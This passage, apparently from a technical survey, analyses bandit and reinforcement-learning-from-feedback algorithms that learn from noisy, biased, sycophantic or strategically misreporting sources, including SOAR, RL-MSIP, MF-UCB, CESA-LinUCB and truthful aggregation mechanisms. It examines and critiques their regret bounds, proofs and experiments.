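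Much of this penalty comes from giving all reports equal weight. Once the learner has estimated the variances, it can weight each report by the inverse of its source's variance, so a report from the good source counts 100 times as much as one from a bad source. Ten random queries then provide about 11% of the information that ten queries to the good source would, and the penalty falls from a factor of 90 to about nine. Random choice can't avoid the rest of the penalty, because nine queries in ten still go to sources that reveal very little.

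Alternatively, the learner could search for the best source first and then run an ordinary bandit algorithm with it, but this fails when the sources are nearly equal. To tell a variance of 1.00 from one of 1.01, the learner needs on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, queries. It makes all of them on one fixed arm, and if that arm is 0.1 worse than the best, the search adds about 1,000 to the regret. Picking the wrong source would have added only 1%, or about 11. The learner could stop once the variances are within some tolerance of each other, but the right tolerance depends on the unknown variances.

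### SOAR

The algorithm of Anand and colleagues, SOAR (Source-Optimistic Adaptive Regret minimization), looks for the best arm and the best source at the same time.

1. Query every source equally often about one fixed arm, and calculate a confidence interval for each source's variance. Drop any source whose lower bound is above another source's upper bound.
2. Pull every arm several times through one of the remaining sources, and query every remaining source several times, to get initial estimates.
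3. In every later round, pull the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on its mean reward, through the source with the lowest lower confidence bound on its variance.

Step 3 applies the reasoning of UCB1 twice. A source can have a low bound because it is precise or because the learner has rarely used it, so SOAR keeps trying sources until it has enough evidence to rule them out.

Each report helps with both searches. It improves the estimate of the arm's mean, whichever source it came from. It also improves the estimate of the source's variance, because SOAR measures how far the source's reports on each arm stray from their average, then pools the results over all arms. The learner can therefore compare sources in step 3 while pulling arms that look good. If two sources are almost equally noisy, it may switch between them indefinitely, but this barely affects its performance.

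Leaving out logarithmic factors and the cost of steps 1 and 2, SOAR's regret is at most of order

σ*²·Σ log T/Δ_i + √(K·Σσ_j²),

where σ* is the smallest standard deviation, the first sum runs over the inferior arms and the second over the sources. The first term is what a learner would achieve if it had known the best source from the start. In the example it is about 5.5, compared with 498 for random choice. The second term, about 6.7, is the cost of finding the source, and it does not grow with T.

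The second term arises because SOAR also gives all reports equal weight. With Gaussian noise and a million rounds, SOAR may query each source with σ = 1 up to about 1,000 times before abandoning it, according to the analysis. The 9,000 reports from these sources have as much total variance as 900,000 reports from the good source, and SOAR never removes them from its averages. Weighting the reports by precision would eliminate most of the harm.

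The cost of step 1 is a more serious problem. The theorem requires

1024·η⁴·ln(12M/δ) / v²

queries to each source, where η is the largest possible error in a report, δ the allowed probability of failure and v a tolerance that the user chooses. With that many queries, step 1 removes every source whose variance exceeds the smallest by more than v. In the example η must be at least 1. With v = 1 and δ = 0.05, step 1 then takes about 8,000 queries per source, or 80,000 rounds. If the fixed arm is one of the inferior ones, this adds 8,000 to the regret, eight times what random choice loses in the whole million rounds. It also need not remove any of the nine bad sources, whose variance exceeds the best one's by only 0.99.

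A smaller tolerance makes this worse. The worst-case guarantee for SOAR is of order (σ* + √v)·√(KT), plus terms for the first two steps, so it clearly improves on random choice only if √v is close to σ*. With v = 0.01, step 1 would need about 80 million queries per source. The bound shows that learning which source is best need not affect how regret grows in the long run, but it does not show that SOAR as specified improves on random choice over realistic horizons.

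The experiments are more encouraging, though they can't have followed the theorem's schedule. In simulations with Gaussian rewards, regret rose linearly during steps 1 and 2 and then flattened. Over 20,000 rounds with five arms and three sources, one much less noisy than the others, SOAR started worse than random choice but finished well ahead of it. With ten arms and eight sources of gradually increasing variance, SOAR also beat the method that searches for a source first.

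Anand and colleagues tested SOAR on real data from 15 MovieLens reviewers who had all rated the same 500 films. Each reviewer was a source, and each film was an arm whose mean reward was its average rating from those reviewers. SOAR quickly settled on the reviewer with the lowest variance and had lower regret than both alternatives over 20,000 rounds. With the parameters listed for this test, the theorem would require about 5 million queries to each reviewer in step 1, so the version they ran must have used far fewer.

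The film test also fits the model poorly. Anand and colleagues set each reviewer's noise equal to the variance of that reviewer's ratings across the 500 films. A reviewer who gives every film three stars has zero variance and would count as the perfect source, although those ratings don't help identify the best film. A reviewer's dislike of a film is also a bias, since the reviewer would give the same rating if asked again. The test shows that SOAR can find the source with the least variable ratings, but in real data that source may not be the most informative.

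### Many judges for every comparison

If the sources may be biased, the learner can't rank them by their scatter, but it can consult all of them and rely on their total error being limited. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for comparisons.

In each of T episodes (K in their notation), the learner attempts a task that may take many steps. A fixed reference policy, such as an existing approved system, makes its own attempt, and each of M sources reports which attempt was better. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's attempt with probability p*_t, which depends on the difference in true reward through a known link function. Source m prefers it with probability p_t^m instead. The sources may deviate in any direction and may react to what has happened so far, but each source's total deviation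 is limited:

Σ |p_t^m − p*_t| ≤ ω.

This is like the corruption budget for a single source, but it limits changes in probabilities and applies to each source separately. Regret is the sum over all episodes of the best policy's chance of beating the reference minus the learner's chance, both according to the ideal judge. When each episode is a single pull, the problem is a dueling bandit in which every arm is compared with the same reference arm.

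If the sources were perfect, the learner could average their answers. The average of M independent answers has a variance of at most 1/(4M), so using four sources instead of one halves the random error. Averaging doesn't remove a deviation that all the sources share.

The algorithm, RL-MSIP, therefore fits a model of the judge by weighted least squares. Let q_t be the model's probability that the learner's attempt in episode t was better, and let f_t^m be 1 if source m preferred that attempt and 0 otherwise. The algorithm chooses the model that minimizes

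Σ_t w_t · Σ_m (q_t − f_t^m)².

The weight w_t is 1/√max(1, Υ_t), where Υ_t measures how much predictions for pair t differ among the models that still fit the data, relative to how much they differ for earlier pairs. As in CW-OFUL, the robust algorithm for linear bandits, familiar kinds of attempt get a weight of 1 and unusual ones get a smaller weight, so the algorithm does not need to identify which answers are wrong.

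RL-MSIP then picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the reference. To keep the calculations stable, it fits the model to a sample of past episodes that favours the most informative ones.

For rewards that are linear in d features, and when the learner knows how its actions affect the course of an episode, regret is at most of order

d·(√(T/M) + ω),

up to logarithmic factors. More sources reduce the first term, which comes from random error, but not the second. The table shows the part in brackets for 10,000 episodes.

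| Sources | √(T/M) | Total with ω = 50 | Total with ω = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 600 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 550 |
| 25 | 20 | 70 | 520 |
| 100 | 10 | 60 | 510 |

The two terms are equal when M = T/ω², which is four sources if ω is 50. Going from one source to four reduces the total by a third, and going from four to 100 reduces it by another 40 units but takes 25 times the labelling effort. Extra answers are free in this model, so the bound can't be used to decide how many sources are worth paying for.

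### Why more judges can't remove the deviation

Shi and colleagues prove that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order max{√(T/M), ω}, up to logarithmic factors. They construct one hard problem for each term in the maximum.

For the random error, all the judges are perfect. One of d arms beats the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ, and the others win half the time. Each pull yields M answers, so the learner collects evidence M times as fast as with one judge. It still can't reliably find the better arm in T episodes if Δ is about √(d/(MT)). Each episode spent on another arm loses Δ, so the total loss is of order √(dT/M).

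The example for the deviation has two arms. One beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/T, and the other with probability 1/2. Every source ignores the attempts and answers by tossing a coin, so it deviates by at most ω/T per episode and stays within its budget. As with the earlier pairs of arms, no signal can separate these two, however many sources there are. The learner therefore picks the wrong arm half the time on average and loses ω/2 in total. With T = 10,000 and ω = 50, the hidden advantage is 0.005 and the loss is 25.

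The upper and lower bounds on regret depend on T, M and ω in the same way, but they differ in their dependence on d. With ten features, the upper bound is of order 10ω, while the lower bound is only of order ω.

The construction depends on all the sources hiding the same signal. If half of them overstated an arm's chances by 0.05 and the other half understated them by 0.05, the average would be exactly right, yet the bound would still count each source's full deviation. The bound is therefore pessimistic when sources err in different directions. It can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the sources' random errors are independent. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of 0.1, 100 sources reduce the random error only as much as about nine independent ones would.

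Ignoring the deviation altogether can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues consider an optimistic learner that pools all the answers with equal weight and uses confidence intervals that allow only for random error. They state that its regret can be of order min{ω√T, T}. They support this by turning the problem into a corrupted linear bandit and citing earlier work, and do not construct the harmful deviations themselves. Leaving out constants and the factor d, the regret is 5,000 when T = 10,000 and ω = 50, compared with about 100 for RL-MSIP with four sources.

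The attack on UCB1 from the discussion of corrupted reports is an example. Suppose arms A and B beat the reference 70% and 40% of the time, and the learner runs UCB1 for 10,000 rounds on the pooled answers of ten sources. All ten vote against A whenever the learner pulls it. After 11 such pulls, A's score is 0.409. If B's average stays at 0.40, its score never falls below 0.413, so the learner doesn't return to A. It loses nearly 3,000, although each source has deviated by only 7.7 in total.

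With a single source, the same attack took 94 pulls and a total distortion of about 66. Adding sources made the pooled learner easier to mislead, because its confidence intervals shrink as the number of answers grows, even when all the answers are wrong in the same way.

### When the deviation does not fade

This guarantee is of little use when a source's deviation is constant, just as a guarantee based on a corruption budget is of little use when the bias is constant. If a source consistently prefers the better attempt 55% of the time when the ideal judge would prefer it 60% of the time, ω is 500 over 10,000 episodes and 5,000 over 100,000. The regret bound then grows in proportion to T, and extra sources hardly affect it, as the last column of the table shows. The lower bound means that no other algorithm could give a better guarantee for every set of sources with such a budget.

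A learner with such sources may still do well, because the budget counts every departure from the ideal probabilities, including those that leave the better arm ahead. For example, if the learner's attempts are better than the reference by 3 units of utility, an ideal judge with a rationality parameter β of 1 prefers them 95.3% of the time, and a source with β = 0.8 prefers them 91.7% of the time. Over 10,000 episodes, ω is then about 360. Yet the source is more likely to prefer the better option in every comparison, so a learner that relied on it alone could still find the best arm. Nearly all the teachers in the hidden utility bandit would exhaust a small budget in this way.

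Like CW-OFUL, RL-MSIP needs an upper limit on ω, and its regret may be linear if the true ω exceeds that limit. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M) as a default, since a deviation of that size at most doubles the regret bound. With 10,000 episodes, the default is 50 for four sources but 10 for 100 sources. A designer who adds sources and keeps using this formula gets a lower regret bound but less protection against bias.

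Extra judges help even less if the learner has to discover how its actions affect the course of an episode. The bound then gains a term of order

√(H²·D³·T),

where H is the number of steps in an episode and D the number of features that describe the dynamics. This term doesn't shrink with M, because all the judges watch the same two attempts, and a second opinion about an attempt reveals nothing new about what the learner's actions do. With five steps, two features and 10,000 episodes, the term is about 1,400, while the most that extra judges can save is 100, again without constants. A bandit has no dynamics to learn, so there the term vanishes.

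### Cheap sources with a known limit on bias

A budget on total deviation allows a source to be very wrong for a while. An older approach instead limits the bias of every report and gives the learner a more expensive, unbiased source. The main example in *The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit* (Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2016) is an advertiser who can show an ad for a full hour or for a few minutes. The short test is cheaper but biased, because people respond differently to an ad they see for longer.

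Each way of testing an arm is called a fidelity. Fidelity m has a cost λ_m, and its average report on any arm lies within ζ_m of that arm's true mean. The learner knows both numbers. Costs rise and the bias limits fall from one fidelity to the next, until the last has a limit of zero. A pull of arm a at fidelity m adds

λ_m·(μ* − μ(a))

to the regret, so showing a bad ad for a minute does less harm than showing it for an hour. The true mean counts even in a cheap test. Otherwise the learner could do well by running clickbait, which attracts many clicks in a short test and disappoints later.

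Kandasamy and colleagues adapt UCB1 to this problem. Their algorithm, MF-UCB, works as follows in each round.

1. For every arm and fidelity, add together the average report, the usual confidence radius and the bias limit ζ_m. The result is an upper bound on the arm's true mean.
2. Give each arm the lowest of its bounds as its score, and choose the arm with the highest score.
3. Starting with the cheapest fidelity, check whether the confidence radius is still at or above a threshold γ_m. If it is, pull the arm at that fidelity. If not, check the next one up, and use the most expensive fidelity if all the others fail the check.

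The threshold is necessary because a cheap source stops being useful at some point. Even if the learner knew the cheap average exactly, the true mean could lie anywhere within ζ_m of it. With Gaussian noise, the threshold is

γ_m = ζ_m·√(λ_m/λ_{m+1}).

At this value, the learner has spent as much on the cheap fidelity as it would need to spend on the next fidelity to shrink its radius to ζ_m.

For example, suppose the cheap source costs 1 and has a bias of at most 0.1, the accurate source costs 100, and the best arm has a mean of 0.7. The threshold is then 0.01. Consider an arm with a mean of 0.4 for which the cheap source has no bias. Even after allowing for a bias of 0.1, the learner can tell that this arm is at least 0.2 below the best, so it can rule the arm out with cheap pulls alone. The regret from this arm is about 7.5 log T, compared with 333 log T if the learner uses only the accurate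 source. An arm with a mean of 0.65 is too close to the best for the cheap source to rule out. Cheap pulls of this arm add 500 log T of regret before the learner switches to the accurate source, which then adds the same 2,000 log T as it would if used alone.

Whether the cheap source reduces the total cost therefore depends on how many arms it can eliminate. With 100 arms, five of them too good for the cheap source to rule out, the main cost factor in the bound falls from 10,000 (100 × 100) to 600 (100 × 1 + 5 × 100). If all the arms were close to the best, the cheap pulls would only add to the cost.

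Adding a source can even increase the regret. Suppose the designer inserts a source with a cost of 99 and a bias limit of 0.099 between the other two. It provides almost no information beyond what the least accurate source provides, but MF-UCB has to query it repeatedly before moving on to the most accurate one, which adds about 510 log T to the regret from the arm at 0.65. Kandasamy and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the bias limits fall quickly from one fidelity to the next. With that assumption, MF-UCB is nearly optimal under certain conditions.

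SOAR stops using a low-quality source as soon as it has found a better one, because all sources in its setting cost the same. MF-UCB instead starts with the worst source because it is cheap, and treats its estimates as accurate only to within a known bias limit. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation* (2016) points out that a learner can get stuck on the option that looks best in a cheap approximation if it mistakes the approximation for simply a noisier version of the target. The paper also extends MF-UCB to choices from a continuous range.

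### Cheap sources that improve with use

Later work by Poiani et al. and Wang et al. extended multi-fidelity bandits to identifying the best arm with a stated confidence and to other definitions of regret, but kept the bias limits fixed. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong et al., 2026) lets these limits change. It is motivated by cheap sources, such as simulators or language models used as judges, that their owners can recalibrate as they collect more data.

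The TACC algorithm is designed for a model with two sources, in which the cheap source's error on an arm can change each time the learner queries it on that arm. The learner knows a limit U(n) on the sum of the errors over the first n cheap queries. Apart from noise, the average of those n reports is therefore off by at most U(n)/n, which replaces the fixed ζ. TACC follows the same rule as MF-UCB until the cheap source's confidence radius falls below the threshold. It then delays moving to the expensive source if a few more cheap queries would reduce the bias limit enough to be worthwhile. The extra queries on an arm may cost no more in total than one expensive query.

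Lu and colleagues prove that this can save a lot on arms that the extra queries are enough to rule out, because a fixed number of cheap queries replaces a number of expensive queries that grows with log T.

The source's improvement may help few arms, because the average still includes all the early, less accurate reports. Since the total error U(n) cannot fall, s more queries after the first n can reduce the bias limit by at most a fraction s/(n + s). With ten arms, up to 10,000 queries, an error probability of 5% and a threshold of 0.1, the learner makes about 3,000 cheap queries on an arm before it reaches the decision. If an expensive query costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the learner can then make at most 100 more cheap queries, which reduce the bias limit by no more than about 3%. Only arms that were already close to elimination can benefit from so small a change. A learner that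 discarded its oldest reports could benefit from the improvement much sooner, but it would need a limit on the source's current error as well as on the total.

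## Sources that mislead in particular contexts

When several people answer the same questions, a learner can infer how reliable each person is from how often they agree, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene used this idea in 1979 to estimate the error rates of clinicians who had assessed the same patients. The method doesn't assume a limit on the sources' bias or total deviation, but it does require an assumption about which side is usually right, and that assumption can fail when people are honest about some subjects and not others.

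### What agreement between annotators reveals

In the Dawid-Skene model, each annotator has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true answer. Annotators make their errors independently. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) analyses yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally common. Annotator i is right with probability (1 + θ_i)/2, where the reliability θ_i is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses, and −1 for someone who is always wrong.

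If the answers count as +1 and −1, the product of two annotators' answers has an average of C_ij = θ_i·θ_j. Three annotators are then enough to work out the size of each reliability, because

θ_k² = C_ik·C_jk / C_ij.

Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so their reliabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The average products of each pair's answers are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which gives θ₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Based on agreement alone, the first annotator's reliability could therefore be either 0.8 or −0.8.

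More data on how often annotators agree can't show whether they are better or worse than chance. On yes-or-no questions, annotators who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as annotators who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Bonald and Combes resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the annotators' reliabilities, measured so that chance is zero, add up to more than zero. This is weaker than requiring an honest majority, because a few accurate annotators can outweigh many who are slightly worse than chance. The closer the sum is to zero, the more questions the learner needs. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) allows some annotators to answer arbitrarily, but still assumes that the honest ones are better than random and that there are more than K² of them, where K is the number of possible answers.

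The Dawid-Skene model also gives each annotator a single confusion matrix for all contexts. Suppose eight of ten annotators are always right in 90% of contexts and always wrong in the rest. Each has a high overall reliability of 0.8, but the majority is always wrong in the other 10% of contexts. The learner could fit a separate model to each kind of context, but would have to determine the sign of the annotators' reliabilities separately in each one.

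### The contextual social bandit

In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) build a bandit model of sources that mislead in particular contexts. Their main concern is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with someone's beliefs instead of reporting the truth. For example, an evaluator might mark arithmetic honestly but approve whatever a user already thinks about politics.

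In each round the learner sees a context x, pulls an arm a and receives a hidden reward R(x, a) between 0 and 1. Each of M evaluators then reports

R(x, a) + b_m(x, a) + noise,

where b_m is evaluator m's bias, which can depend on both the context and the arm. An evaluator is trustworthy in a context if their bias there is at most a tolerance ε for every arm. Regret is calculated from the hidden rewards. An evaluator who misleads in a fixed share of contexts will eventually exceed any budget for cumulative deviation that grows more slowly than T.

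Ghasemi and Crowley claim that no learner can succeed from the evaluators' reports alone if fewer than half the evaluators are honest in some contexts. Suppose such contexts make up a share μ of the T rounds, and the better of two arms leads by Δ in them. According to their theorem, every learner then has worst-case regret of at least ΔμT/4.

The proof compares two worlds with opposite best arms and wrongly states that the reports have the same distribution in both. For example, there could be two arms, A and B, one with a reward of 0.7 and the other with 0.4, and ten evaluators, two of them honest. The eight dishonest evaluators follow a fixed script that favours B. The honest ones favour A in the first world, where A is better, and B in the second, where B is better. All ten therefore agree only in the second world, so a learner can tell the worlds apart by checking whether anyone disagrees.

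The paper's introduction describes a better argument, in which the honest and dishonest groups swap roles between two worlds. Two evaluators favour A and eight favour B in both worlds, but the two are honest in the world where A is better, and the eight are honest in the world where B is better. Because the reports are the same, the reasoning behind the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards implies that the learner's regret in one of the worlds is at least ΔμT/2, twice the published bound. With a gap of 0.3 and disputes in 10% of 10,000 rounds, that is 150. The evaluators' records in other contexts don't help if all ten are honest there.

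This argument proves that a learner fails if it doesn't know whether the majority is honest. The published theorem is stronger because it fixes the honest share below one half, and the learner might know that share. The argument doesn't cover that case, since a learner that knew that only two of the ten sources were honest could side with the smaller group and be right in both worlds.

Dishonest evaluators can defeat this strategy by splitting into groups. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) points out that when honest raters are a minority, some of the others can imitate them in everything except which items they favour. Suppose two of a bandit's ten evaluators favour arm A, two favour arm B, and six give every arm the same score. Either pair could be the honest one, and knowing that 20% of the evaluators are honest doesn't show which.

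| Construction | Reports if A is better | Reports if B is better | Honest evaluators | Can the learner tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published proof | 2 favour A, 8 favour B | 10 favour B | 2 in both worlds | Yes |
| Two groups swap roles | 2 favour A, 8 favour B | 2 favour A, 8 favour B | 2 or 8 | Only if it knows the honest share |
| Equal groups swap roles | 2 favour A, 2 favour B, 6 neither | 2 favour A, 2 favour B, 6 neither | 2 in both worlds | No |

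The theorem's conclusion therefore survives, but it needs the third construction.

### Checking the evaluators

A small amount of reliable information can help distinguish honest sources from misleading ones. Steinhardt and colleagues consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection and can rate a few of them personally. Honest raters roughly agree with one another, so they form one large group. If honest raters make up at least 20% of all raters, there can be at most five separate groups that large, and the manager can use their own ratings to tell which group to believe. The number of ratings the manager needs depends on the desired accuracy and on how rare good items are, but not on the size of the collection.

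The manager can also use the size of the majority to decide which answers to check, as in *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021). In a simplified version, 20% of workers never make mistakes. If more than 80% of all workers agree on an answer, at least one of them must be a worker who never makes mistakes, so the answer is correct. If the majority is smaller, the manager can check the answer. If it is wrong, that single check identifies more than half of the workers as people who make mistakes.

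Both methods treat reliability as a fixed property of each person. Ghasemi and Crowley's earlier paper, *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026), does the same. Its method occasionally compares each evaluator's report with a verified value and lowers the evaluator's weight in proportion to the discrepancy. Biased evaluators' weights shrink exponentially as long as each has a larger average discrepancy than every truthful evaluator. Context-dependent bias can violate this condition. Suppose an honest but noisy evaluator has an average discrepancy of 0.1, while a biased one is off by 0.02 in 90% of contexts and by 0.6 in the rest, an average of 0.078. A single trust score would favour the biased evaluator, even in the contexts where they mislead.

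### CESA-LinUCB

The contextual version gives each evaluator a trust score that depends on the context. It relies on audits, which tell the learner, with probability p in each round, whether the arm it pulled was a good choice. Audits cost nothing, unlike the paid observations in the active bandit, and the learner can't choose when they happen. The algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, works as follows in each round.

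1. Predict from the context how trustworthy each evaluator is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Estimate each arm's reward as a linear function of the context, add a bonus for uncertainty, and pull the arm with the highest total.
3. Collect all the evaluators' reports. If there is an audit, label each evaluator as reliable or unreliable according to whether their report roughly matches it, and adjust the trust predictions.
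4. Add the reports to the data for the chosen arm, each weighted by its evaluator's predicted trust from step 1.

Ghasemi and Crowley state that regret is at most of order

√(T·V/p) + d√T + εT,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from rounds in which the learner trusts someone it shouldn't. V is the VC dimension of the trust boundary, a measure of how complicated the division between trustworthy and untrustworthy contexts can be. For a flat boundary through d features, V is d + 1. The second term is the usual regret of a linear bandit. The third is the effect of small biases that the definition of trust allows, and it is linear in T. The table gives the terms for d = 20, V = 21, audits in 5% of rounds and a tolerance of 0.01.

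| Rounds | Misplaced trust | Learning the rewards | Tolerated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,050 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,500 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 205,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |

A smaller tolerance reduces the last term, but fewer evaluators then qualify as trustworthy. If none qualify in any context, the learner gives every report a weight near zero and learns almost nothing about the rewards, since it uses audits only to judge evaluators. The theorem doesn't exclude this case, although its bound can't hold there. The bound omits a factor that a lemma in the same paper includes. If the learner keeps only a share ρ of the reports' total weight, the second term should be d√(T/ρ).

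The proof has a more serious gap. It counts a regret of at most 1 for each round of misplaced trust and treats the remaining rounds as uncorrupted. But the biased reports keep their original weights in the data, so they continue to distort later choices. An ordinary optimistic learner can lose on the order of C√T from total corruption C. Here C can be of order √T, so the regret could be linear in T. Using the estimator from CW-OFUL, the robust algorithm for linear bandits, should fix this, because that algorithm's loss from corruption is of order dC.

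The theorem also assumes that an audit labels each evaluator correctly more than half the time in every context. This is less likely to hold for evaluators who approve of everything. When the learner pulls a good arm, the audit and their report are both positive, so they look reliable. As the learner improves, it pulls good arms more often, so the labels become less accurate. Comparing reports on good and bad arms in similar contexts would expose these evaluators, but the algorithm assesses each report separately.

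### How often audits are needed

Ghasemi and Crowley say that the factor 1/√p in their upper bound matches their lower bound and can't be improved in general. But their lower bound concerns the time needed to tell two worlds apart. With a fixed gap, that time is on the order of 1/(pμ) rounds, of which about 1/p are disputed. If p is 0.05 and the gap is 0.3, the learner waits about 20 disputed rounds for an informative audit and loses at most about 6. This loss doesn't grow with T, but the first term of the upper bound does.

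Whether a matching bound exists depends on what an audit reveals. If it shows whether the chosen arm was the best one, a single audit in a disputed context is enough to resolve the role-swap example, however small the gap. If it instead returns a random 0 or 1 whose average is the arm's true reward, the learner gets about pT such audits and can't reliably detect a gap below roughly 1/√(pT). Missing a gap of that size adds regret on the order of √(T/p), which would match the claimed rate. The paper's proof uses both descriptions of an audit and never makes the gap depend on T.

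### Tests with an 80% adversarial majority

Ghasemi and Crowley tested CESA-LinUCB in simulations with 20 features, five arms and ten evaluators. Two evaluators were honest. Three told the truth in half of all contexts and inverted the reward in the other half. Five ignored the context and gave every arm a score of about 1. CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off near 100, while the regret of an ordinary linear bandit algorithm that used all the reports grew linearly. A version that used the median report did even worse.

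The 80% majority was less hostile than it sounds, because five of its members approve of everything. They raise all scores equally, so they don't affect which arm has the higher average. In half of the contexts, the other five evaluators are all truthful, and the average is higher for the better arm. In the other half, three liars outnumber two honest evaluators, and the average is higher for the worse arm by a tenth of the true gap. The median probably did badly because five of the ten scores are nearly identical, which limits how much the other five can change it.

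The trust scores worked as intended, giving honest evaluators most of the weight, those who approved of everything very little, and those who lied in some contexts an intermediate weight that changed with the context. Auditing fewer than about 1% of rounds was not enough to learn whom to trust, and auditing more than 5% brought little further improvement. Over 5,000 rounds, these rates correspond to 50 and 250 audits, and 50 is few for estimating how trust depends on 20 features.

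Ghasemi and Crowley planned a comparison with a learner that uses only the audits and ignores the evaluators' reports. They call it important because it would isolate the value of the reports, but their discussion of the results doesn't mention how the learner performed. It would probably have performed poorly, since it would have only 250 yes-or-no audits to estimate 20 unknown weights for each of five arms. The simulations used no real annotators, and the mixture of evaluators never changed.

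### Sources that gain by misreporting

The evaluators in this model don't react to the algorithm, but real annotators may change their answers to gain influence or money, or to steer the system towards their own preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several remedies, including payments that reward honesty and learning rules under which annotators gain nothing by lying.

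Payments can encourage honest reports by making people bear the consequences of what they report. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) finds that, without payments, groups usually benefit from misreporting when a system tries to maximize total satisfaction. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging each annotator for the harm their report does to the others, which makes honest reporting each annotator's best strategy whatever the others report.

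Without payments, removing the incentive to lie can greatly reduce annotators' average satisfaction. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators with different values who each want the final policy to suit them. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by lying. They prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either always obey one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options. Average satisfaction can be low in the first case because the other annotators may hate that annotator's favourite, and in the second because everyone may dislike both options.

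The limit is less severe if preferences are linear in d features and the available policies can combine those features freely. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues estimates each annotator's feature weights and takes the median of each weight. Someone whose weight is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. With n answers from each annotator, the gain from lying is at most of order √(d/n), and the policy's shortfall is at most of order

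√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out factors for how well the data cover the options. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten features and 100 annotators, both terms are about 0.32 when each annotator gives a million answers.

A learner can do better when it can later check answers against the truth. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes a mechanism for this case, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) develops it further. In each round, N workers report probabilities, such as the chance that a road is congested. The platform uses their weighted average, learns the truth, and adjusts each worker's weight. Each worker wants to maximize their total weight over all rounds.

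A careless adjustment rule invites lying. Suppose a worker gets a weight of 1 if their report is within 0.2 of the truth (0 or 1), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes there is a 60% chance of congestion can expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8. Hao and Duan instead multiply each worker's weight by

1 − α·L,

where L is the squared error of the report, averaged over the round's questions, and α is a small constant. A worker minimizes the expected squared error by reporting their true belief. In the example it is 0.24 for a report of 0.6 and 0.28 for a report of 0.8. Honesty therefore also maximizes the worker's expected weight. But a worker's influence depends on their share of the total weight, and someone who tried to maximize that share could still gain slightly by lying.

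With this rule, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most

3√(T·ln N / 2).

For ten workers and 10,000 rounds, this is about 322. If the workers were honest anyway, the platform could use Hedge, a standard method that multiplies each weight by exp(−ηL). For squared error, a textbook result limits Hedge's regret to 2 ln N when η = 1/2, which is 4.6 for ten workers regardless of the number of rounds. Guaranteeing honesty therefore replaces a constant bound with one that grows with √T, although the true regret may be lower than the bound.

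Hao and Duan prove that Hedge gives workers a reason to exaggerate, but the effect can be small. With η = 1/2 and one question per round, a worker who believes the probability is 60% does best by reporting about 63%. If the belief is accurate, this adds about 0.001 to the expected squared error per round, or about 10 over 10,000 rounds. This extra error grows linearly with the number of rounds, so the truthful mechanism has the better guarantee over a long enough horizon.

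The mechanism requires the platform to verify every answer, whereas CESA-LinUCB requires audits in only a small share of rounds. Verifying every answer may be realistic for traffic, where road sensors eventually reveal what happened, but not for matters of taste. Verification errors also weaken the guarantee. If the platform records the wrong answer with probability at most 1%, a worker's best report stays within 0.01 of their true belief, but the regret bound rises by 0.02 per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds.

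## Learning from a person who is still learning

The sources described so far may be noisy, biased or dishonest, but the learner's choices don't affect how much those sources know. Even in Cheng and colleagues' model of human error, the limit on the error shrinks on a fixed schedule whatever the learner does. In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, a person doesn't know at first which arm is good and learns from the arms that a robot pulls for them. For example, someone organising a desk may need to try several layouts before they know which one suits them. A robot can show them layouts they would never have tried, but it can't feel whether a layout is comfortable.

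Each round has three steps.

1. The person asks for an arm, based on the earlier pulls and rewards.
2. The robot sees the request and pulls either that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

Regret depends on the arms the robot pulls. The person can pass on only what they have found out, unlike the teachers in the hidden utility bandit, who know the utilities from the start. If the person starts with no special knowledge, the robot can't do better than the best standard bandit strategy.

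### When the person already favours the best arm

The easy case is a person who knows what they want but sometimes asks for something else by mistake. Each request is then an independent random draw, and the best arm is the most likely one. The robot can simply pull the arm that the person has requested most often so far. If the person asks for the best arm with probability f* and for arm i with probability f(i), Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's expected regret is at most

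Σ Δ(i) / (√f* − √f(i))²,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms.

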